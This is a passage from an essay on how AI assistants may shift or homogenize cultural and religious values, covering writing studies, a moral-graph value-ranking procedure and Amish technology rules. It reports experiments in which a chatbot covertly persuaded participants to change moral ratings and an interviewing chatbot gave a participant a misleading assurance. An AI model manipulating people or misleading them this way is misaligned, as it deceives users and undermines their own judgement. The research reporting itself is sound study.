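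On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and local people's answers started at about 0.34. Translating the question did not reduce it, and mentioning the user's country reduced it by less than 0.01. Telling the model to answer as a local brought the distance down to 0.31, and asking for a prediction brought it down to 0.27. Asking for a prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three ways of naming the country helped only slightly, and by about the same amount.

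The remaining distance makes the models look worse than they are, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the answers of a whole population. If half of a country's people think divorce is always justifiable and half think it never is, any single answer will be far from what many of them think, so even a model with perfect information about the country could not reach a distance of zero.

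The models adjusted best on religion, such as how important God is to people, and badly on democracy and trust in institutions. They seem to have learned the broad contrasts between countries but not the finer ones. A smaller model built for Arabic did no better. When it was asked to predict how people in Arab countries would answer, its answers moved slightly further from theirs.

Luther and Brown also told their models which culture to answer from. This brought the answers of seven of the eight models closer to those of the right countries overall. But when asked for French answers, every model was closer to the United States than to France.

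These results are discouraging for a member of a tradition who wants advice that starts from her own premises. The most effective instruction was to describe people like her from the outside. Telling the model where she came from, as an ordinary user might, changed little. A country is also a poor proxy for a tradition. A strict Catholic in Montreal who asked for a typical Quebecer's answer would get one that assumed contraception was acceptable.

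### Indian writers with American suggestions

A model's leanings matter to a tradition only if they affect the people who use the model. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether they affect writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, each of whom had always lived in the same country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and then an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans got suggestions from GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in gray as they typed, and they could press a key to accept them.

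The suggestions made everybody faster and made the Indians' texts more like the Americans'. The researchers used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the lists matched. Without suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When both groups had suggestions, it was 0.54.

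Greater similarity between the two groups' writing could come from a change in either group, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and Americans who had them with Indians who did not. The suggestions brought the Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted writing, and the Americans' writing 0.12 closer to the Indians'. Both changes are small, but the Indians' was nearly twice as large. This may be partly because the Indians relied more on the suggestions, which supplied about 53 percent of their text and 42 percent of the Americans'.

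The emails are the clearest evidence that more than the choice of topic changed, since an email asking for leave doesn't need to mention a festival or a dish. A simple program could tell whether an Indian or an American had written an unaided email 83 percent of the time. For emails written with suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60 percent, compared with 55 percent for guessing "Indian" every time. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions removed about as many errors from the Americans' writing as from the Indians'.

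Two texts about Diwali illustrate the change. A participant who wrote without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, honoring cows and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but no goddess, and wrote mostly about sweets, new clothes, gifts, family gatherings, and "happiness and warmth." Similarly, a text about biryani written without help described the Malabar coast style, with nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with suggestions described "rich flavors and spices."

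The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. Christmas was always the first festival GPT-4o suggested, yet about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas with suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24). Three of the Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favorite food and none of those without suggestions did, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

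The experiment measured writing and did not ask participants afterward what Diwali meant to them. A person who leaves Lakshmi out of a paragraph may still pray to her that evening. The danger to the tradition comes later, if most of what a child reads about Diwali describes gifts and family dinners. She would then understand it as a holiday much like Christmas, though her parents never decided to drop the goddess. In Kymlicka's terms, she would still have the option of celebrating Diwali, but its meaning would have changed.

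Something like this seems to be happening to writing in general. In their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) attribute it to how the models work. A language model learns to predict likely next words, so it favors common phrases over unusual ones. People adopt these phrases in their own writing, and developers later train new models on that writing. They cite evidence that writing styles have already become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. Dhingra adds that people who brainstorm with a model come up with more similar ideas than they otherwise would.

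### A chatbot that recommends nothing

Most of that evidence concerns words and ideas, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examined values, using assistants that were supposed to leave the thinking to the user.

In the experiment, 200 adults in the United States each completed three tasks. In each task, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. All three requests involved a conflict between someone's own interests and other people's. One was about an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law to protect the family's reputation. Another was about a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away, although his family relied on him for half the rent and for the care of a younger sibling. The third was about a better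 job in a city where the person's partner didn't want to live.

The groups differed only in the second task. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for particular values. The 50 people in the control group instead read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the request. This text used material from the same three models and appeared on the same screen under the same label, "Thinking partner." Nobody had AI help in the third task.

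The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into four broad groups:

- openness to change, which includes independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement, which means achievement and power
- conservation, which includes tradition, conformity and security
- self-transcendence, which means concern for other people and the wider world

Rahman and colleagues counted openness and self-enhancement as personal focus and the other two as social focus. Participants rated each item from 1 to 6, and the researchers subtracted each person's average rating to see which values people put ahead of others. The main score was personal focus minus social focus.

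All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the second task, people who had talked to ChatGPT had moved 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) further toward personal focus than the control group. The difference was 0.38 points (0.46 standard deviations) for Claude and 0.31 points (0.37 standard deviations) for Gemini. These effects are about as large as those in earlier experiments where psychologists deliberately tried to change people's values.

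The effect faded quickly. After the third task, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About two-thirds of this narrowing came from the chat users moving back, and the rest from the control group, which kept drifting slowly toward personal focus.

It isn't clear what caused the shift. The chats took a few minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and people had to write messages, so longer and more active thinking might have had the same effect without any AI. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' Western leanings caused it. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, which fits that explanation, but no group used an assistant with different leanings, so the experiment can't test it.

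Participants who liked or trusted an assistant more did not reliably shift more than others. An elder therefore could not tell from his congregation's opinions of an assistant whether it was influencing them.

### Was this a move toward liberalism?

The shift came mainly from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the control group. This rise is not liberalization, because a father can highly value achievement and power while giving his daughters no say in whom they marry. Chat users' average ratings for concern for others barely changed, and those values fell in relative importance mainly because users rated other values higher.

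Another dimension in Schwartz's scheme, which runs from conservation to openness to change, is closer to liberalization. Each group's movement on it can be calculated from the reported size and direction of the group's average shift. The three groups that chatted moved between 0.12 and 0.21 points toward openness, and the control group moved 0.14, so the conversations seem to have added almost nothing to the drift that occurred without them. On the dimension from concern for others to self-enhancement, the chat groups moved about 0.35 points toward self-enhancement, while the control group moved very slightly the other way.

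A longer study might still find a move toward openness, and these averages have wide margins of error. The participants were American adults who take part in online studies, and the researchers didn't analyze religious believers or members of strict communities separately. Someone who had grown up with arranged marriage might have responded to the stepfather's demand quite differently, with or without a chatbot.

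Although the chat users had moved in the same direction, their rankings of values did not become detectably more alike. By the third task, they differed less from one another in how strongly they preferred some values to others, but not in which values they preferred. Their advice did not become more uniform either, although each person's advice borrowed words and ideas from their own chat. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small amount of convergence.

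The Indian writers, by contrast, did become more like the Americans. The tasks may explain the difference, because GPT-4o's autocomplete often offered everyone the same few openings, whereas a chatbot responds to what each person has just written. A community that used a chatbot instead of autocomplete could therefore avoid becoming more uniform, but its members' priorities could still shift.

A shift that lasts only a few minutes can matter if people make a decision during those minutes. The researchers didn't score which side the advice favored, so it is unknown whether the chats changed what people recommended. But the 23-year-old in the second request had signed a lease. If he had talked it over with an assistant on the evening he signed, he might have cared about his family as much as ever by the next morning but still been bound by the lease. An assembly that votes to sell its common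 land right after a session with an AI system runs the same risk. Waiting a week before the vote would be a simple precaution.

### A chatbot told to persuade

The effect of a chat lasted much longer in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 people in Hong Kong, most of them students in their early twenties. For each of eight short scenarios, participants rated how immoral an act was, from 1 to 9, and then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In one scenario, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In four of the chats, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating without saying so, and in the other four it talked about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

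The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 26 people who had given some low ratings, the average for those scenarios rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the chat and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who came back for the follow-up, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly changed after the chats about cats and dogs.

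Some of this might have happened without persuasion. People who give a high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one next, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. The average for the harmless chats combines high and low ratings, so it would stay the same even if both had moved toward the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. An experiment in which the chatbot argued for strictness or leniency at random would be more convincing.

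Participants' views on how much to punish the wrongdoer changed only a little, and not consistently. Because the comparison was with small talk, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the father and his son for five minutes.

The effects of persuasion may have outlasted those of neutral help because the two experiments measured different things. Two weeks later, the students in Hong Kong rated the same father and the same teacher again, and they may have remembered what they had decided. The Americans had moved on to a new request for advice and were answering general questions about what mattered to them. Conclusions about a particular case may last longer than a change in general priorities, whoever prompts them.

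If so, the quick fading in the American experiment is not very reassuring for traditions. A sect that forbids travel one day a week would lose members who decided against that rule, even if they became no more independent or ambitious in general.

The students rated the persuading chatbot and the chatty one about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the students hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. The evidence is indirect, but if this interpretation is right, it bears on whether members could have refused. A villager in Senegal who disliked the lesson on cutting knew what the facilitator wanted and could argue with her or stay away, but the students had no such warning.

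### What years of use might do

All of these experiments measured the effect of a single session, but many people use assistants every day, and traditions change over decades. A simple calculation shows that the cumulative effect depends heavily on how much of one session's effect remains when the next begins.

For example, if each session adds 0.4 points of personal focus, roughly the effect of one chat in the American experiment, and a share *k* of the accumulated shift persists until the next session, then the shift is 0.4 after the first session, 0.4 + 0.4*k* after the second, and 0.4 + 0.4*k* + 0.4*k*² after the third. As the sessions continue, the total approaches 0.4/(1 − *k*).

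| Share that persists (*k*) | After 1 session | After 2 sessions | After 5 sessions | After many sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 2.00 |

If none of a chat's effect persists, a thousand chats have no more effect than one. If 80 percent persists, the total effect is more than twice the initial standard deviation among the American participants, enough to turn a person who put others first into one who clearly did not.

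The third task in Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that *k* is close to zero after a single chat. It may be higher for people who use an assistant ten times a day, since each effect has less time to fade before the next. Or each session may have less effect as people get used to the assistant. Family, prayer and neighbors also pull people back between sessions, though this may weaken if the neighbors use the same assistant.

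The formula also assumes that the whole shift fades at the same rate. If 99 percent of it faded at once and 1 percent were permanent, each session would leave a lasting shift of 0.004 points. An experiment with 200 people couldn't detect that, but it would add up to 2 points over 500 sessions, which is less than a year and a half of daily use.

Nobody has measured how much of the effect persists over years of use, so we can't tell from these experiments whether assistants will change traditions a great deal or hardly at all. To measure this, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people different assistants for a long time and ask about their values on days when they hadn't just been chatting. They would learn more about liberalization if they also asked participants whether they felt free to question their community's leaders or leave, and included some people from communities where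 that was difficult.

Rahman and colleagues also point out that people asked about their values straight after a chat may report priorities that the chat has temporarily raised. This is a problem for any procedure in which an AI system interviews people about their values and then ranks the answers.

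## The moral graph: an AI procedure for collecting and ranking values

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group with funding from OpenAI, has built a procedure in which a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them, other people judge which of the resulting values are wiser, and a program combines their judgements into a map called a moral graph. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe the procedure and a trial with 500 Americans. They hope AI companies will train models on such graphs. If companies do, a graph's judgements about religion could affect what a chatbot tells religious people.

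### From an interview to a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues take their definition of a value from Charles Taylor, the philosopher who defended Quebec's language laws. He sees values as standards that people use to make choices and that matter for more than their usefulness. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is only a practical standard, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which is a value.

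Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third was about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. After the participant said how ChatGPT should respond, a chatbot based on GPT-4 asked about times they had acted on the same concern, or about people they admired, and what they had paid attention to. If someone gave a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect.

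The chatbot then wrote a value card with a title, a short instruction to ChatGPT and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes. If someone else had already produced nearly the same card, the system showed the participant that card and asked how well it fit.

Next, GPT-4 picked pairs of cards in which one value might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it wrote a story about someone who went from living by the first value to living by the second. Participants read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. In one, the narrator had relied on discipline and felt exhausted, until they saw during a chat about astronomy how much more curiosity could achieve. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser than another in a given situation if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other one. The wiser value may clarify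 what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

If most voters agreed that the person had become wiser, and few thought the opposite, the system drew an arrow from the first card to the second. It labeled the arrow with a situation, such as advising someone in distress.

A program then ranked the cards with PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results. A card ranks higher when arrows lead to it from cards that also rank high. In a simplified version, each card gets 1 point plus 85 percent of the score of each card with an arrow to it. If arrows lead from card A to card B and from B to card C, then A scores 1, B scores 1.85, and C scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.57. C comes first, although nobody compared it with A. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage, and liken it to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person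 they know, then asking those people the same question.

### What the participants thought

The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers were slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, Republicans endorsed their cards more strongly than Democrats did.

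The participants judged only the procedure, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. The Institute expected satisfaction to fall once graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

*Wise AI*, a follow-up by Klingefjord, describes a completed grant, for which he raised $5,550, to generate training data and fine-tune an open-source model. Another follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to markets and governments, but describes this kind of work as "still mostly theoretical."

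### A Christian considering an abortion

One woman in the trial answered the abortion question by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. Klingefjord and colleagues had an AI model rate the answers for ideology, and hers got the highest score of any answer to that question. They had told the model to count strong judgements about other people's lives, and attempts to persuade, as signs of ideology. By that standard, almost anyone who states a commandment plainly counts as ideological.

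The chatbot asked about her own life. In college, she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Since then she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She tried to think of other people's feelings and looked to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot turned her answers into a card called "Religious Adherence," under which ChatGPT should "help the user adhere to their religious beliefs."

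She approved of the card as long as the user was a Christian. She believed, based on her Bible, that other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She still said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the card in the published transcript doesn't include her condition.

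The chatbot's assurance was misleading. The Institute wanted to train one model for Republicans, Democrats and people of every culture, and to use the graph to choose that model's values.

The interview had also changed her position. She had said that God forbids killing, but the card doesn't mention killing, and it applies to every religion equally. Her claim about what God commands had become a request that a chatbot respect its users' beliefs. Liberals often handle religious disagreement this way, and the change happened before anyone had voted on her card.

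Her card was in a part of the graph about religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth." Under that card, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants "widely endorsed" it as wiser. They don't report how many people voted, how many disagreed, or whether anyone compared the two cards directly. The system tended to show people stories close to their own concerns, so believers may have had more say than others on the religious cards, but it didn't limit the vote to them.

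In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues say that in 89 percent of cases, people with lower-ranked cards endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. But the result they cite is that 89 percent of participants thought their card had ended up in a fair position, which is a different claim. A losing candidate may think the votes were counted fairly without thinking the better candidate won. The figure also covers all three questions, so it doesn't show what religious participants thought.

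An arrow from adherence to personal growth would record a liberalizing move as a gain in wisdom. Someone who makes that move gives more weight to her own conscience, and so is freer to question or revise what her church taught her. A model trained on the graph would favor the personal growth card with the next Christian girl who asked about an abortion. It might help her explore what her faith meant to her, whereas the woman in the trial had wanted the model to tell the girl not to have the abortion.

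A Christian could still welcome the winning card. Many Protestants think a personal relationship with God matters most in their religion and that following rules is a poor substitute. The woman in the trial might have liked the card too, since she said she had matured in her faith, but for her that meant stricter obedience. One person could vote for the card because they understand "growth" as she did, and another because they think it leaves room to disobey, and the program would count both votes for the same card.

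### How the wording could produce the result

"Adherence" suggests following rules, "growth" suggests improvement, and "faith-anchored" reassures believers that they won't lose anything important. The vote might have gone the other way if the same lists had been titled "Faithfulness to God" and "Keeping the parts of faith that feel right." GPT-4 wrote the cards, and since OpenAI's models tend to lean toward Western answers, it could have given the more liberal card the more attractive title without anyone intending it.

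The stories may have had a stronger effect than the titles, because each is about someone who changed and is glad of it. GPT-4 could just as easily have written about a man who realized, when his father fell ill, that he had kept only the easy commandments. Many voters would probably agree that he became wiser by learning to obey. The woman's move from pro-choice views to a stricter faith would also have made a good story.

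Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway voters. They suggest using real stories from users' conversations instead. Researchers could also show half the voters a story in which someone moves from adherence to personal growth, and the other half a story in which someone moves the opposite way. If most voters in both groups said the person had become wiser, their votes would depend more on GPT-4's writing than on which value is wiser.

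Small steps can also add up to a large change that most people would reject. Another card in the graph, "Informed Autonomy," was the most common one among participants who had had or considered an abortion. If voters judged personal growth wiser than adherence, and informed autonomy wiser than personal growth, for the same situation, autonomy would rank above adherence without anyone having compared the two. If 70 percent of voters approved of each step, as few as 40 percent might approve of both.

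The Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI system could one day add values and arrows to a graph, and that people could check its reasoning. It recognizes that this would work only if a series of sound steps didn't lead to a "biased or bizarre" graph. But voters who check one step at a time couldn't easily notice if it did.

### Boyd's objection

In his 2024 New Atlantis essay *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, Brian Boyd groups the moral graph with attempts to write one ethics for all of humanity, an approach he calls assimilation. He admires the work and thinks it is probably the best proposal of its kind. But he doubts that any company would weigh the values of competing traditions fairly, and he quotes MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* to explain why: "Power lies with those who are able to determine what the alternatives are." MacIntyre argues that voters and consumers may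 choose among the options, but an elite controls what those options are and how they are presented. Boyd fears that a procedure meant to find out people's values could shape them instead.

The trial gives him plenty of support. The researchers chose the three questions, and GPT-4 wrote the cards and stories and selected which cards to compare. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 arrows cover at most 100 of them. Participants could change their own cards and reject any story they read, but they couldn't ask for a comparison that GPT-4 hadn't selected.

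Boyd cites a demonstration in which one of the researchers plays a parent whose son hates taking Ritalin and is bored at school. A model guided by the graph responds with a suggestion to talk to the doctor, then a question about what a good day at school would look like for the boy. Boyd might tell another father that the boy is right and should leave that school, perhaps to be taught at home. He thinks OpenAI would never let ChatGPT give this advice, because of the bad publicity.

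That is a guess about OpenAI, and the question about a good day could lead the parent to the same conclusion. But the model's answers drew on three cards, "Balanced and Individualized Approach," "Informed Autonomy" and "Comprehensive Information and Critical Thinking," which are all about helping someone reach their own decision. A grandmother or a priest who simply told the parent what to do would do poorly by all three standards, even if the advice was good.

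Boyd would prefer a separate AI system for each tradition, such as one for Orthodox Jews and another for classical liberals, and wants communities to choose their technology as deliberately as the Amish do.

### Can a format be neutral?

Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that participants recognized themselves in the cards. Even when the system had merged a participant's card with a similar one, 95 percent said the result represented them well. If GPT-4 had been turning conservatives into liberals, conservatives should have been the most likely to complain, but the Republicans in the trial were especially pleased.

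This is good evidence that few people felt misrepresented, but weaker evidence that the cards contained what people would have said without help. Edelman and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the 2024 paper, later warned that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell users' own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. They were criticizing methods that store values as plain text, which they think are easier to manipulate than structured cards. But a chatbot also wrote the cards after a conversation. Participants approved their cards and voted right after the chat, when their priorities may have temporarily shifted, as the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggests.

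Edelman and colleagues come closer to answering Boyd when they argue that a method can constrain the form of values without constraining their content, much as grammar limits how people build sentences but not what they say. The cards do leave room for loyalty, reverence and other values that liberals tend to neglect.

They have much less room for a command. The Institute treats "Talk to the local religious leader" as a rule and looks for the reason behind it, which might be that the girl needs wise mentors. But a believer may think a priest's office gives him an authority that a wise aunt doesn't have. In a footnote, the Institute concedes that some rules aren't based on a value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else the person cares about. If someone thinks God's commands need no further reason, the chatbot would be replacing the most important part of her answer.

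The later work offers a way to fix this. Edelman and colleagues separate norms from values, and one approach they describe recognizes a rule as a norm only if the relevant community accepts or practices it. A church's ban on abortion could then be recorded as that church's norm. They also say that whether a change is an improvement should be judged from the point of view of the person who holds the value, or of the moral community. If so, the church's members should be the ones to vote on whether personal growth is wiser than adherence. They might still choose personal growth, but it would then be much easier to call the change their own.

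### A tool that looks for disagreement

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, does not rank values. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed it for disputes such as abortion, where they think expecting agreement is often unrealistic or inappropriate. Their paper, *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, follows John Stuart Mill, who argued that people understand their own beliefs better after meeting a serious opponent.

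The user picks a topic and tells an AI system what they believe, why, and how strongly. They can correct the system's summary of their views. A second system writes a profile of someone who holds an opposing view, and a third uses the profile to argue with the user. The third system also tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Other systems then analyze the conversation for the user.

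The woman in the trial would probably have fared better here, because the summary could have stated her belief that abortion is murder and nobody would have voted on it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also doubt that a change of opinion is a sign of success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale after talking to an AI system may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to something that sounds authoritative. The same doubt applies to someone who has just read a persuasive story and says the narrator became wiser.

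But CONSIDER also rates users on "epistemic humility," which includes how much uncertainty they admit. A believer who is sure that Jesus is the only way to God would score badly on this measure. The system also chooses the opponent. A Christian who argues with another Christian about what the Bible requires may come away with different doubts from one who argues with an atheist.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they built the tool on liberal norms of individual autonomy and open debate, and that it could do harm in communities with other ideas about moral authority. They recommend designing future versions with such communities. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but nobody has yet measured its effect on users.

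### Would everyone end up in the same place?

The Institute sees the trial as a sign that people disagree about values less than they think. Of the 71 comparisons with enough votes to judge, only 2 showed serious disagreement about which card was wiser. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, gives reasons to expect much less agreement after long reflection, even with superintelligent advisers.

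One reason is that people have hardly begun to reflect. Everyone in the trial lived in the same country and spent only fifteen minutes with the same chatbot. People who start with similar values will probably still be close after a little reflection, but they may be very far apart after much more.

Much of today's agreement is also about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing diseases. Once the diseases are gone, the first may favor a life of unvarying bliss that the second finds almost worthless.

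Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, people may avoid learning them, or may find them so strange that they don't care to act on them. If there are none, there is no single set of correct views for people to converge on. They would start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much a simple theory should count against a strong feeling. Even two people who became utilitarians might never agree on which experiences were best.

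This weakens the prediction that reflection would make every tradition liberal. If the direction of change depends on where people start and which advisers they trust, some traditions could become stricter while others liberalized, and they could end up disagreeing more than they do now.

But this weakens the prediction less than it may seem to. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which is a very demanding test. Traditions could all become more liberal without converging that closely. Every community on Earth could let its daughters refuse a marriage, for example, and people would still disagree about God, pleasure and the value of wilderness.

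Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in bargaining than in agreement. Groups that want different things can often trade, so that each gets most of what it wants. This could suit a small tradition well. A sect that wants one valley and one silent day a week is asking for almost nothing from a civilization that has settled other stars. A religious group that wants everyone to worship its God is harder to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two groups who worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with environmentalists.

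But they also warn that the results of bargaining depend on how much power each side has and on what happens if talks fail. A majority could vote to ban something it doesn't care about, even if a minority treasures it. If the sect and its neighbors fail to agree, the neighbors lose very little, while the sect may lose its valley. So the sect might accept the neighbors' schools and AI tutors in return for staying, even though no argument had persuaded it that they were better. If this happened in many places, the largest traditions could remain as different from one another as ever, while the small ones came to resemble their large neighbors.

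## The Amish and new technology: can a tradition set its own terms or decline?

The Amish are a small Christian group whose movement began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. They have stayed clearly different from the much larger society around them, and they still travel by horse and buggy. About 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, some 10,245 more than a year earlier, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Their number doubles about every twenty years.

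Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as young adults. Population growth alone is weak evidence that the young find the life worthwhile, because even if only half of a couple's five children joined, an average of 2.5 new members would replace every two. The share who join is better evidence, and it matters for Habermas's claim that even the Amish can last only by convincing their members.

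### How a church district decides

Each Amish church district has its own Ordnung, or rule of life, which covers dress, work and technology. There are 3,285 districts, most with 20 to 40 households, and no headquarters makes rules for all of them. The Ordnung is almost always unwritten. Members promise to obey it at baptism, knowing that the church may discipline or even excommunicate them if they don't.

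The historian Nolt writes in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. Only men can be leaders, though, and a bishop can slow a change by keeping it off the agenda, or let it happen by ignoring it. Anyone who wants something new has to make the case for it. But the reviews mostly reaffirm old customs, which leaves people room to experiment between meetings. A man might use a new tool in his shop for months or years while others talk about it, until the district gradually accepts it or asks him to stop.

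The Amish judge a technology mainly by what it would do to the community. An Amish publication that Nolt quotes finds nothing wrong with cars in themselves, but warns that families who use them freely end up leading separate lives. Many Amish will therefore ride in a car but not own one. Without their own car, they have to find a driver and ask, so they can't drive off whenever they like.

Members don't always follow the rules. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes repeatedly meeting people who owned cell phones although their churches forbade it. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of her research, calls this an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the devices but seldom stop business owners from using them. Ems thinks this arrangement gives people freedom to adapt. It also means that members may already depend on a technology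 by the time their district votes on it.

### A century of arguments about the telephone

In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, put telephones in their homes. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their phones together. The church had decided that callers miss too much without the other person's face, dress and silences. But phones were useful, so neighbors built shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Businesspeople later moved theirs closer to their shops. Some still advertise a half hour in the early morning as the best time to call, because they stand by the phone then.

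Amish builders began using cell phones in the early 1990s, on sites that didn't have phone lines yet. Many people saw the phones as a version of something the church already allowed. The phones later gained cameras, texting and, after 2007, fast internet access, which most churches had long forbidden. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own cell phone warned a group of young people about the privacy a phone gives its user. He thought people can't consistently make good choices on their own, and that a phone in a pocket hides their choices from everyone else.

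By 2015 some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had settled on a box that connects an ordinary handset to the cellular network, and members with cell phones gave them up. The box is too big to hide and can't send texts or show videos. Ems describes a similar device, the black-box phone, in a settlement that sent out about a hundred construction crews a day. Each crew shared one phone, and everybody could hear the calls.

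Other districts decided differently. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones had been common for at least a decade by 2015. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, a very strict group, wouldn't speak into any phone and asked their neighbors to make calls for them.

Outsiders invented the telephone, but the Amish added the booth and the shared box as ways of using it. Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, similarly added an option for computers by building one without an internet connection. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells perhaps 400 a year, and that some communities welcomed it with joy while others banned it for being too much like a computer.

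### ChatGPT on a flip phone

AI has reached Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people in the United States. Daniel Wengerd, a minister there, belongs to a church that forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and filtered internet access, according to QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). He used a chatbot to help write his wife a Valentine. Lewis Wengerd, 21, dialed 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone to research an excavating machine when he had no computer handy, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*.

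Few Amish have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried it. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is under 2,000 people.

Lewis's call shows a weakness in rules about devices. His church had banned smartphones to keep certain things out, but a phone it had approved could still reach an AI system. The call was also private. If a district wanted an assistant on the same terms as the black-box phone, it might put one in a shared workshop and have people talk to it out loud. For now, distance from the device partly limits private use. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, can't ask a chatbot questions in bed. In an interview that Harrison Dupré quotes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, he said, "the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips."

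### Boyd's proposal: start from the common life

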